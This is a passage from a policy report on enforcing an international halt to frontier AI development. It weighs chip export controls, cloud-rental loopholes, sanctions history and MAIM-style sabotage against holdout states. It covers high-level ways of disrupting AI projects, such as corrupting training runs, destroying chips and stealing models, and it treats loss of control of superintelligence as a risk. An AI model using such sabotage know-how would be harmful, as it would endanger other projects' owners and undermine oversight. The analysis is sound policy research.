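"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a standard measure of chip speed. An H100 scores 15,840, so the threshold is about 760 H100s for each data centre or group of linked data centres. At the chip speeds MIRI assumes, 760 H100s would reach the MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about fifteen days, so a Chinese company could pass that ceiling while staying within the American rule. A coalition enforcing a halt would have to set its limit far lower or, as Scher and colleagues propose, monitor what renters do with the chips.

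Renters can also hide by using shell companies, disguising their internet addresses, or spreading training runs over several data centres, according to Tan. Cloud companies could inspect what their customers run but generally say they don't, partly for privacy. The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States, because renting a chip there does not count as an export. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would let BIS regulate both kinds of rental.

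The new rule seems to have had an immediate effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks put loans for related projects on hold, and that data centre owners with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. This suggests that the United States could have stopped much of the earlier leakage if it had chosen to.

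The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, supports the same conclusion. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. The department put Megaspeed under trade restrictions on 23 November, after the matter became a public scandal.

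Rhodium Group also estimates that if the United States stopped smuggling, restricted rental and withdrew the H200 licences, it would have 12 times as much AI compute in 2027 as Chinese firms could use at home or abroad, instead of 6 times. Assuming the American total is about the same either way, Chinese firms would get roughly half of their compute through those three channels without these measures.

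By 2030 the result depends mostly on how quickly China's own chip production grows. With firm enforcement, the American advantage would be 17-fold if that production grows slowly, but only 5-fold if it grows quickly. If the United States instead lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the advantage falls to 5-fold or 3-fold, respectively. Rhodium Group thinks an inconsistent policy between these two is most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

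Denying chips would not amount to a halt even if it left a country with only a seventeenth of America's compute in 2030. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and that country could still train models far above the ceiling they propose.

### Do controls buy time or build a rival?

People who agree that China is behind in chips disagree about how much this has held back its models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, calls the chip controls "incredibly successful" and puts American models at least several months ahead of China's. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judged in August that China was level with the G7 countries and their partners in models, although the G7 side dominated semiconductors and cloud computing.

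Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in this question. It cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. China still has no EUV machines and can't make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies describe the shortage of compute as one of their main constraints. Anthropic attributes the small gap between American and Chinese models to talent, loopholes in export controls, and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. It believes that closing the loopholes and preventing distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months.

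An article on the website Lawfare argues the opposite, that three years of tightening chip restrictions forced China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry, and that the gap in models narrowed as a result. It cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models, where Chinese open models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Those figures reflect price and popularity as much as ability. The gap also narrowed in years when Chinese companies could smuggle and rent many American chips, so the timing doesn't settle whether the restrictions caused it.

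It is also hard to tell how much of China's drive for self-sufficiency comes from the controls. Anthropic notes that Beijing was spending heavily on chips under its Made in China 2025 programme years before the controls began. But Tan reports that Beijing has increasingly required Chinese technology companies to use domestic chips, and that it responded coolly when Washington offered the H200. A government that expects new controls has good reason to accept worse chips now if it gains a supply that other countries cannot cut off.

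Both sides may be right about different periods. In the next few years, the lack of machines and memory probably holds China back more than the extra motivation helps it. Later the balance could reverse, and Rhodium Group's range for 2030 shows how much the timing matters. A reversal would be a bigger problem for a halt than for a race. An American strategist might be happy with a two-year lead, but Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. If China stayed outside, it would have those decades to build its own supply chain.

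Hardly any other country could do the same. A holdout such as Brazil or North Korea has no comparable chip industry, and if China were a member, the holdout would have no large supplier to turn to. Denying chips would therefore probably work better for a coalition that included both the United States and China than it has for the United States.

### How better algorithms weaken the limit

Denying chips also becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold improvement each year, so after three years the same ability would take 1/27 as many operations (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). The 16 H100s that anyone could keep without monitoring could then match a run at the ceiling in about 27 days (730 ÷ 27) instead of two years.

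The length of the run depends heavily on the rate of progress. If research restrictions slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, the same run would still take seven months after three years. If they stopped progress completely, it would continue to take two years.

| Yearly fall in the operations needed | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 8 months | 27 days | 3 days |
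| 1.5-fold | 16 months | 7 months | 3 months |
| None | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |

A model at the ceiling is not supposed to be dangerous, so better methods would at first shrink the safety margin. Suppose the dangerous level is a run of 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. If methods improve threefold each year, the 16 chips could match that in a two-year run after a little over six years. If they improve 1.5-fold each year, it would take about seventeen years. A holdout with thousands of chips would get there much sooner in either case.

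The threefold rate is an average over years of uneven progress. It comes from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which Scher and colleagues use throughout. Ho and colleagues also estimate that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would shorten the two-year run to about a hundred days, perhaps with no warning.

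A holdout working alone might fall well short of the threefold rate. That rate comes from a world where thousands of researchers publish their ideas and test them on huge numbers of chips. Anthropic argues that finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute, so a country without chips should also make slower progress on software. Members of the agreement would stop publishing new methods too. Denying chips and banning research would therefore reinforce each other, but the holdout could still use what researchers have already published.

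The rate could also be higher than it was in 2024, because AI systems now do part of the research. A holdout could use its remaining chips to run an existing model that looks for better training methods. Scher and colleagues concede that if AI can substantially automate AI development before a halt begins, members will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Denying chips would be a poor way to control how a holdout runs models, since it could use the models and chips it already had.

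Denying chips to a holdout that already has many would slow it, but wouldn't gradually reduce what it can do as its chips wear out, as MIRI hopes, unless research outside the coalition almost stopped. If a fifth of the chips fail each year, the holdout can't replace them, and algorithms improve threefold a year, what it can do with the remaining chips still grows by a factor of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 each year. It would shrink only if algorithms improved by less than a factor of 1.25 a year.

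### Minerals, Taiwan and escalation

Export denial is among the least dangerous measures in the plans, since it is done openly, kills nobody and is easy to reverse, as the United States showed with the H20 chip. But a government can't reverse the target's response. If a holdout has built its own chip factories by the time the coalition offers to sell again, the offer is worth much less. Tan similarly argues that Washington can use cloud controls as a bargaining tool only once.

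China could retaliate strongly because it dominates the supply of critical raw materials, whereas most holdouts could do little. In 2025, Beijing imposed sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, in response to American tariffs and the extension of US export controls to subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies. The two governments then suspended their measures in a one-year truce. Tan reports that China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs, and could restrict them again at any time.

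A full cutoff would probably bring a larger version of the same exchange. It would hurt people far from the AI industry, such as car workers, which would give their governments a reason to leave the coalition. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay against the controls, puts their cost to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, not counting the cost of lost minerals, which it expected to grow. According to the essay, Japan and the Netherlands joined unwillingly and still object to parts of the policy. A coalition would depend on both governments for much longer.

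If China were a member, its control of minerals would help the coalition. MIRI proposes restricting outsiders' access to raw materials for AI hardware, and China could do that more effectively than anyone else.

The greatest danger in a chip cutoff aimed at China is that Beijing might act against Taiwan. The Cairo Review essay argues that it might do so if it believed American companies were close to AGI with chips from TSMC. An American halt would weaken this motive, but only if Beijing believed the halt was real. A cutoff would also remove one reason for restraint. As long as Chinese companies can buy, rent or smuggle TSMC's chips, a war that stopped its factories would disrupt their supply too.

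Seizing the factories probably wouldn't solve China's problem, because they would still need parts and service from ASML and other foreign suppliers. But Beijing might still gain from stopping everyone else's production. Nobody can say how likely this is, and a decision to invade would depend on much more than chips. But a war could do so much harm that even a small increase in its likelihood would be a serious drawback. A cutoff aimed at another holdout would mostly avoid that risk.

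If China did join, Taiwan would be easier to deal with. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept the rules without signing, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Denying chips also works slowly, which leaves both sides time to negotiate. But a holdout with a large stock of chips will have the most chips relative to its rivals on the day the cutoff begins. If it expects its position to weaken, it may start a large training run at once, and the coalition would then need something faster than an export ban.

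## Do sanctions and rewards bring holdouts in?

Export bans limit what a holdout can build but don't change what its government wants. To change that, the plans rely on economic penalties for staying out and rewards for joining. Past sanctions suggest this would work on many countries, especially those that trade heavily with the coalition and have no great ambitions in AI. Sanctions have a much worse record against governments that were already building a forbidden weapon.

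### The offers and the penalties

The main reward MIRI proposes is computing power. Members could use the coalition's data centres for socially useful AI, and poorer members would get technical help. The United States and China would do much of the monitoring in the expensive early years. They would also pay for the agreement's central bodies, since executive council members fund the regular budget under the draft by Scher and colleagues. The technical body could also let members exceed the training limits for work it considered safe.

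The offer of computing power would give outsiders less reason to join if they could use it without joining. MIRI's plan would deny outsiders access to supervised chips, though members might still let them rent some remotely. The book draft is stricter, and its *Article I* allows only members to own or operate AI chips. A coalition could compromise by renting outsiders whatever computing power members didn't need, at a higher price.

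A ban on importing holdouts' AI services would hurt a country with a large AI industry, but most countries have few AI services to export. Asset restrictions freeze the money and property that a government, its companies or its officials hold abroad. Visa bans keep a holdout's citizens out, which could backfire if they trap AI researchers who would rather leave. A coalition worried about talent should probably still admit engineers when it bans officials.

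The strongest economic measure is an embargo, in which members stop most or all trade with a country. Scher and colleagues leave open how severe these measures should be.

### How often sanctions work

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) examined 174 cases from 1914 to 2000 to find out how often sanctions succeed. It scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the countries imposing sanctions got their way, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. A case counted as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, so a partial victory was enough as long as the sanctions had made a real contribution.

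About a third of the cases pass this test. Hufbauer, in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* (2014), extended the count to 224 episodes and found 76 successes. *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports an academic consensus that sanctions produce some meaningful change in behaviour about 40% of the time.

Sanctions are more likely to work when the demand is modest. In the 2007 study, they worked about half the time when the goal was modest, such as freeing a political prisoner, and in 19 of 62 cases when the goal was to weaken a country's military or force some other major change of policy. Giving up ASI would be a major change for a country that was working on it, but a fairly modest one for a country that wasn't.

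In the cases about other major policy changes, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 5.5% of its national income, while failed ones cost only 0.7%. Sanctions also succeeded more often against democracies (47%) than autocracies (28%), and more often against friendly countries (46%) than hostile ones (19%). Seven of the nine successes against hostile countries involved military force or the threat of it. These are correlations, and governments don't choose their targets at random, but they suggest that sanctions are less likely to make a hostile autocracy give up an ASI project.

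The political scientist Robert Pape thinks even a one-third success rate is far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape 1997), he re-examined the 1990 edition of the same study, which reported 40 successes in 115 cases. He counted a case as a success only if the target made significant concessions after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and if nothing else explained the concessions better. Five of the 40 met both conditions, or about 4% of all 115 cases. Of the other 35, he attributed 18 to force, found no real concessions in 8, reclassified 6 as trade disputes, and considered 3 impossible to decide.

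Some of Pape's corrections are hard to dispute. The study had credited sanctions with making Greece back down in 1925, although the League of Nations had rejected sanctions and sent warships. Other corrections depend on judgement. Pape attributes the end of white rule in Rhodesia to guerrilla war because the economy held up well for the first ten years of sanctions, but sanctions might still have made the war harder to sustain.

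Pape studied what sanctions achieve by themselves, deliberately leaving out whether they make force more effective. Under the MIRI agreement, a holdout building ASI would face both sanctions and force, so his 4% figure is probably too pessimistic as a forecast for the two combined. It is a better guide to how often sanctions would work without the coalition having to threaten force.

### The countries that never try

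Both counts leave out the countries that gave in before anyone sanctioned them. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this omission hides most of what sanctions have done to limit nuclear weapons. He combined statistics on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 with a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He finds that since the late 1970s, sanctions have failed to halt nuclear programmes already running but have deterred countries that depend on the United States from starting one.

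Studies of imposed sanctions could miss much of a policy's effect, because they leave out the governments that the threat deterred. Suppose 50 governments want a nuclear weapon, and the threat of sanctions keeps 40 of them from starting a program. The other 10 start one, and sanctions make one of those governments stop. A researcher who looks only at the sanctions imposed will report a success rate of 10%, although the policy stopped 41 of the 50 governments, or 82%.

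Whether the threat of sanctions worked on Taiwan depends on how researchers define success. Hufbauer credits the threat alone with turning Taiwan away from nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Pape counts the same pressure as a failure because Taiwan went on reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising to stop. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller uses Taiwan and Pakistan to argue that a threat can sometimes stop a programme already under way, if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Of the two, only Pakistan went on to build a bomb.

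Miller's main finding has held up fairly well. In 2019, ISSF, a forum for security scholars, published a roundtable on his later book. The reviewers largely accepted that sanctions had helped to limit proliferation.

This is the best evidence for the MIRI approach. MIRI expects most countries with many advanced chips to depend on trade with the United States, China or both, and those are the countries that a threat should deter. But the threat has to come early and be believable. American threats became believable only after Congress passed laws in the 1970s that required penalties for countries that broke nonproliferation rules. Members of a halt could pass similar laws before any holdout appeared. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, sanctions are optional, so a government considering staying out could hope that its main trading partners would not impose them.

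The countries left over would be the difficult ones. Miller finds that only insulated, inward-looking regimes have pursued nuclear weapons since the late 1970s.

### North Korea and Iran

MIRI calls North Korea and Iran good examples of how the world can deal with a country that pursues a dangerous technology, but they are discouraging examples of what sanctions can do. The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after it tested a bomb in 2006, but Scher and colleagues concede that the sanctions did not stop it. According to Millar, Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *From Crisis to Opportunity*, the country was still enriching uranium after nearly three decades of American pressure. They find that policy towards North Korea had limited success when it included economic and political inducements.

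The clearest success was a 1994 deal, the Agreed Framework, which froze North Korea's plutonium programme for eight years. According to Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (CNAS, 2019), the deal collapsed after the United States repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised, including sanctions relief, and North Korea secretly began to enrich uranium.

Iran had more to lose because it sold oil to the world. Eric Lorber, in a reply to Hufbauer, explains that the United States made foreign companies choose between doing business with Iran and using American financial markets. Many left Iran. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for the lifting of most UN sanctions. This is probably the best recent case for sanctions, although sabotage had also been slowing the programme.

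The United States left the deal in 2018 and brought back its own sanctions, even though Iran was still complying. In August 2025, Germany, France and the United Kingdom triggered a "snapback" clause that reinstated the UN sanctions (Edriss Abadi, *Iran's Nuclear Programme*, 2026).

The pressure since then has badly damaged Iran's economy without producing a settlement. By December 2026, Iran had runaway inflation and the rial had fallen to three million to the dollar, according to *US Treasury says progress made in isolating Iran's economy* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Yet in October, experts and former officials saw only a limited effect on Iran's willingness to negotiate (Morganbesser, 2026, *Trump’s Iran sanctions run into limits*). Iran had also been at war with the United States for over three months that year, so the effect of the sanctions is hard to isolate.

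Miller thinks such episodes have made American promises of sanctions relief less believable. He also cites Iraq, which stayed under sanctions after dismantling its weapons programmes, and Libya, whose ruler gave up his weapons programmes in 2003 and was overthrown in 2011 after a NATO air campaign. A government has no reason to give in if it expects to be punished either way.

Sanctions under a halt would also be hard to lift. Article XII of the MIRI agreement specifies when Protective Actions must end, but sets no conditions for lifting sanctions. The agreement could end sanctions automatically once a country joins and inspectors have checked its data centres, but members' own laws might still keep them in place. When the United States announced a 60-day reprieve for Iran in June 2026, Shalal and Gardner (2026) reported in *Analysis-Undoing the 'tangled nest' of Iran sanctions won't be easy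 or quick* that unwinding four decades of restrictions could take years.

### Treaties that shut outsiders out of trade

Two treaties had more success with a narrower method: their members restricted trade with outsiders in the goods that the treaty covered.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Members may not send chemicals on the first list, such as nerve agents, to countries that haven't joined. Since 2000, members have also been barred from trading chemicals on the second list with non-members, even though some are used in inks and flame retardants. They may sell non-members chemicals on the third list, which industry uses in bulk, but only with a certificate stating what the buyer will do with them.

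A country with a large chemical industry therefore had a commercial reason to join. Before the US Senate voted on the treaty, the trade association for American chemical makers warned that they could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the US stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect, and 193 countries have now joined.

But the trade rules didn't bring in every government that wanted chemical weapons. Egypt and North Korea never signed the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus.

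The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by phasing out chemicals such as CFCs, which were common in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 4 required members to stop buying these chemicals from countries that had not joined in 1990 and, after an amendment, to stop selling the chemicals to them in 1993. Members also stopped importing refrigerators, air conditioners and other products containing CFCs from those countries. They considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals, but decided this was impractical.

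These rules made refusing to join more costly as membership grew. Each new member left outsiders with one fewer country to buy the chemicals from or sell refrigerators to, until they could do neither. The treaty also made joining easier by giving developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members created a fund to pay those countries' additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty.

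A ban on outsiders' AI services would work like Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, which restricts trade with non-members, and cost-sharing would work like the protocol's fund, which helps developing countries comply. The AI ban would be harder to enforce, because a developer can put a model online for anyone to download, and a company can use a forbidden model to design a product that looks like any other. Members of the Montreal Protocol faced a very similar problem with goods made using ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, and gave up on banning their import.

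### When the prize looks decisive

The more important difference is what a country gains by refusing. CFCs were useful but replaceable, and a country that kept making them could gain little more than cheap refrigerators to sell. Article 4 removed most of the profit by cutting off the customers, but a government that wants ASI for military supremacy doesn't need customers.

Suppose sanctions would cost a country 5% of its GDP a year for three years, or 15% of a year's GDP in total. Its government thinks its own AI project has a 20% chance of success, and that success would be worth a full year's GDP. If it ignores the project's cost and dangers, it values the attempt at 20% of a year's GDP. This is more than the 15% it would lose to sanctions, so it stays out of the agreement.

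The government would join if it put its chance of success below 15%, or if the sanctions cost more than about 6.7% of GDP a year. The rewards a country gives up by staying out count too. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time and gives every amount as a percentage of a year's GDP.

| Change | Value of the attempt | Cost of staying out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | Stays out |
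| Chance of success falls to 10% | 10 | 15 | Joins |
| Sanctions cost 7% a year | 20 | 21 | Joins |
| Membership brings benefits of 2% a year for three years | 20 | 21 | Joins |
| The project also carries a 1% risk of a disaster that costs ten years' GDP | 10 | 15 | Joins |
| Sanctions have an even chance of continuing after it joins | 20 | 7.5 | Stays out |
| Success is worth ten years' GDP | 200 | 15 | Stays out |
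| Success is worth ten years' GDP, but the chance is 1% | 10 | 15 | Joins |

Sanctions that cost a country 5% of GDP a year are severe, about as costly as those that forced major policy changes in the study by Hufbauer and colleagues. A coalition might manage 7%. But if the holdout's government thinks ASI is worth ten years' GDP, sanctions would have to cost more than 67% of GDP a year to change its mind, and no coalition could plausibly impose that. The government would then change its mind only if it became less confident that it could build ASI or more worried about the danger. Denying it chips would help with the first, and better evidence about the danger would help with the second.

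The calculation also treats a country's losses as its leaders' losses, which makes sanctions look more effective than they are. Autocrats can often shift the losses onto people with no power. If the leaders bear only a third of the 15% loss, even a small chance of success will outweigh it.

Most countries have so few chips that their chance of building ASI is far below 20%. They might refuse to join out of pride, to avoid inspections, or in the hope of hosting other countries' data centres. Moderate sanctions and a decent offer of computing power could well be enough to bring them in.

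Russia would be among the hardest holdouts to bring in because it is an autocracy on bad terms with the West, has nuclear weapons, and sells fuel that other countries need. In 2014 Hufbauer judged the sanctions over Ukraine a marginal failure, since Russia kept Crimea and continued to support the separatists.

### Could economic pressure escalate?

Sanctions usually carry less risk of war than sabotage or bombing, partly because they are public. But being public also lets the target's leaders blame foreigners for the hardship. Pape argues that nationalism often makes people willing to endure a great deal before giving in to outsiders. Governments can formally lift sanctions quite quickly, but relief can arrive slowly, as it did in Iran.

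A target of sanctions usually responds first by finding other buyers and sellers, and other governments may help it. In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to keep UN experts monitoring the sanctions on Iran, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal* (2026). A halt that included China would close many of these ways around sanctions.

Some targets of sanctions can also retaliate. Arab oil producers cut supplies to the United States and the Netherlands in 1973 over their support for Israel. Neither country changed its policy, but the embargo contributed to an oil crisis that hurt much of the world. A holdout that exports fuel or food could also cut off supplies, and might split the coalition by hurting some members much more than others. Hufbauer notes that the Western allies struggled to agree on sanctions against Russia in 2014 because Europe stood to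 lose much more than the United States.

Sanctions can also seriously harm the countries that impose them, even without retaliation. In August 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened Iran's trading partners with secondary sanctions, which punish third countries for dealing with a target. But he admitted that imposing them immediately could "blow up the global financial system" (Ben Ari, 2026, *Trump’s Iran ‘economic D-Day’ lands as another threat*). If a holdout doubts that the coalition will accept such harm, it may not take the coalition's threats seriously.

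Sanctions leave time to negotiate, but they may be too slow to stop an ASI project that is already under way. In Hufbauer's figures, successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.5 years, while a large training run takes months. He recommends imposing full sanctions at once, because gradual pressure gives a government time to adapt and rally its people. This fits poorly with MIRI's idea of escalating step by step, though a coalition could announce the full penalty in advance and give the holdout a short deadline.

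Sudden pressure can also provoke a country to act before it weakens. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil. Japan's leaders knew their reserves would run down, and they chose to go to war while they still had fuel. A holdout with a large stock of chips and a shrinking economy might make a similar choice. The coalition could reduce that risk by offering from the first day to lift the sanctions as soon as inspectors were inside the data centres.

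## Would the threat of sabotage deter a holdout or provoke it?

Sanctions take years to work, but a large training run takes months. A government that discovers a forbidden run may want a faster response that stops short of open war. One option is sabotage, which means secretly damaging a project, for example by corrupting a model while it trains or disabling the equipment it runs on. Under the MIRI agreement, sabotage is one of the Protective Actions that members should normally take only after trying peaceful pressure.

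Governments can also threaten sabotage, hoping to deter anyone from starting a forbidden project. The threat would probably work best on a small country that couldn't replace what it lost. It is much less likely to make the United States or China give up, and it could push either of them to hide its work.

### The logic of MAIM

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who aren't proposing a halt, made the best-known case for threatening sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a way for rivals to deter each other's bids for AI dominance. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and replies to its critics.

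The case for deterrence starts with what states would fear from a rival's ASI project. A rival that had ASI to itself might invent new weapons quickly enough to disable everyone else's nuclear forces, and one that lost control of ASI would endanger everyone, including its allies. Other states would want to stop the project in either case. If states can detect a bid for dominance in time to disrupt it, and each knows that its rivals can too, none has much reason to spend billions on an attempt that rivals will wreck.

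MAIM's name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

MAIM would let every country keep improving its AI as long as none tried to leap ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They also want rivals to discuss their red lines, agree on a ladder of increasingly severe responses, and avoid fortifying their data centres in ways that look like a drastic escalation. They hope this would hold off a destabilising bid to leap ahead for some years, until states could build something easier to verify. A holdout from a halt would face a similar threat,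 but it would cross the line with much weaker AI, and the countries threatening it would have stopped their own frontier projects.

### Can rivals see a bid in time?

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay from April 2025, David Abecassis compares MAIM with the conditions that deterrence usually needs, and considers the red line its main weakness. Developers automate AI research gradually, so a rival may never be able to identify a day when they crossed the line. Even the developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages of AI improving AI have arguably begun, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering. AI research isn't yet fully autonomous, but developers seem to be approaching that point gradually, as Abecassis expected.

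Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can work without being precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to bring down the American power grid. This is a fair point about vague threats, but a foreign government could easily miss a laboratory automating the last of its research, which would be far less visible than a national blackout.

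Abecassis also finds it plausible that a recursion could move too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have recursion taking months to years to reach ASI, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. This is one of the main questions the debate depends on, and nobody can settle it in advance. If the fast projections are right, a government would have to act well before the line to be safe.

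Acting early makes mistakes more likely. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is rushing towards ASI, when it is really preparing a national cloud service. They could also miss a real advance that came from a better algorithm, which satellites can't detect. American officials from two administrations said that DeepSeek-R1 had surprised them.

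False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose intelligence agencies are watching 20 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for ASI. They recognise a real bid 90% of the time and mistake a harmless project for a bid 10% of the time. On average they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three will be false.

Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government without inspections can't tell when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect spying to come first and inspections to develop from it, as rivals tire of guessing. That could happen, but the period before inspections would be dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection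 from the American research organisation RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close rivals are to AGI, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. A halt would extend that period, possibly by decades. Members could reassure each other with inspections, but they would still be guessing about outsiders.

A halt would at least have a clearer red line. Abecassis recommends red lines that rivals can monitor much earlier, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. Seven months later he co-wrote the MIRI agreement, which sets a numerical limit on training. But a low limit is harder to enforce by spying. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. That is probably true of a project with 100,000 chips, but a project could break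 the MIRI limit with a few hundred chips in an ordinary building.

### Can they stop it?

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be feasible today because security at most AI companies is very lax and the chip supply chain is fragile. Abecassis agrees that states could do damage, but expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it.

Developers save copies of a model as they train it and track its performance closely, so if someone corrupts the model, they can return to the last good copy. A team that noticed the damage after ten days would finish a four-month run about ten days late. Subtler damage might go unnoticed for longer and cause a longer delay, but the saboteur couldn't be sure of that.

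Destroying chips does more lasting harm, provided the saboteur reaches enough of them. If a fraction *f* of the chips is lost and the work divides evenly among the rest, the run takes 1/(1 − *f*) times as long. Losing 11% of the chips would extend a four-month run to four and a half months, losing half would extend it to eight months, and losing 90% would extend it to more than three years. Abecassis doubts that a cyberattack would reach nearly all the chips, because a project's chips may be of several kinds and belong to several organisations, and the owners could turn off the power once they noticed the attack.

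Abecassis has also taken part in war games about AI, in which the teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. Both teams usually kept developing AI, but more slowly. He had not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even military strikes stop AI development altogether in a game, though he calls this a limited sample.

The two great powers would be especially hard to stop. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Mazarr repeats an objection he first made with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A holdout with a single data centre would be far more vulnerable.

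Targets would also learn to defend themselves. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect that a sufficiently motivated government could put its computers underground, spread training over several sites, or rebuild what it lost. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these measures would take resources away from research, and that a state which fortified its project and refused to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions.

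The first half of that reply seems right, but a government might fortify its data centres simply because it was afraid. Several American analysts advise the United States to do so. Mazarr wants it to conceal, disperse and defend parts of its AI industry. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends building resilience instead of restricting AI progress. If Washington took this advice, Beijing would have to guess whether Washington was being cautious or seeking dominance.

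### What happened after Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best-known attempt to slow a dangerous programme by sabotage. The computer worm attacked centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Outside analysts estimate that Iran lost about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges, which matches the 11% that Abecassis cites.

Experts disagree about how long the attack delayed Iran. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported internal American estimates of 18 months to two years, but also that other experts doubted them. A year later, the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued that the evidence for a serious setback was weak, and that Iran had learned from the attack how to protect its plants better.

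Iran replaced the broken machines within months and had about 19,000 centrifuges by late 2013. It also moved its most sensitive enrichment to Fordow, a plant under a mountain, although it had started building Fordow before anyone discovered Stuxnet. American officials blamed Iran for 2012 cyberattacks on American banks and on the Saudi oil company Aramco, where malware wiped about 30,000 computers. Some of the officials saw these attacks as retaliation.

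Stuxnet may have delayed Iran's nuclear programme by anything from almost nothing to two years. It didn't cause a war, and even a modest delay could have been useful, since Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015. But it didn't persuade Iran to stop enriching uranium. It was a poor warning, because its designers reportedly wanted Iranian engineers to blame bad parts or their own mistakes. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if nobody can tell who did it. That may be so, but the target has to know that it was sabotage.

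Iran could replace the centrifuges it lost at Natanz, but most holdouts could not make more advanced chips. If the coalition had already cut off their supply, destroying the chips they owned would set them back much further. Unlike a centrifuge, though, a trained model can be copied. Once a holdout had finished training one, it could keep copies in places that no saboteur knew about, so the coalition would need to act before the training run ended.

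Some sabotage that suits MAIM would harm a halt. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM counts stealing a rival's model as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. Under a halt, theft would leave two governments with the dangerous model.

### Would the threat change a government's mind?

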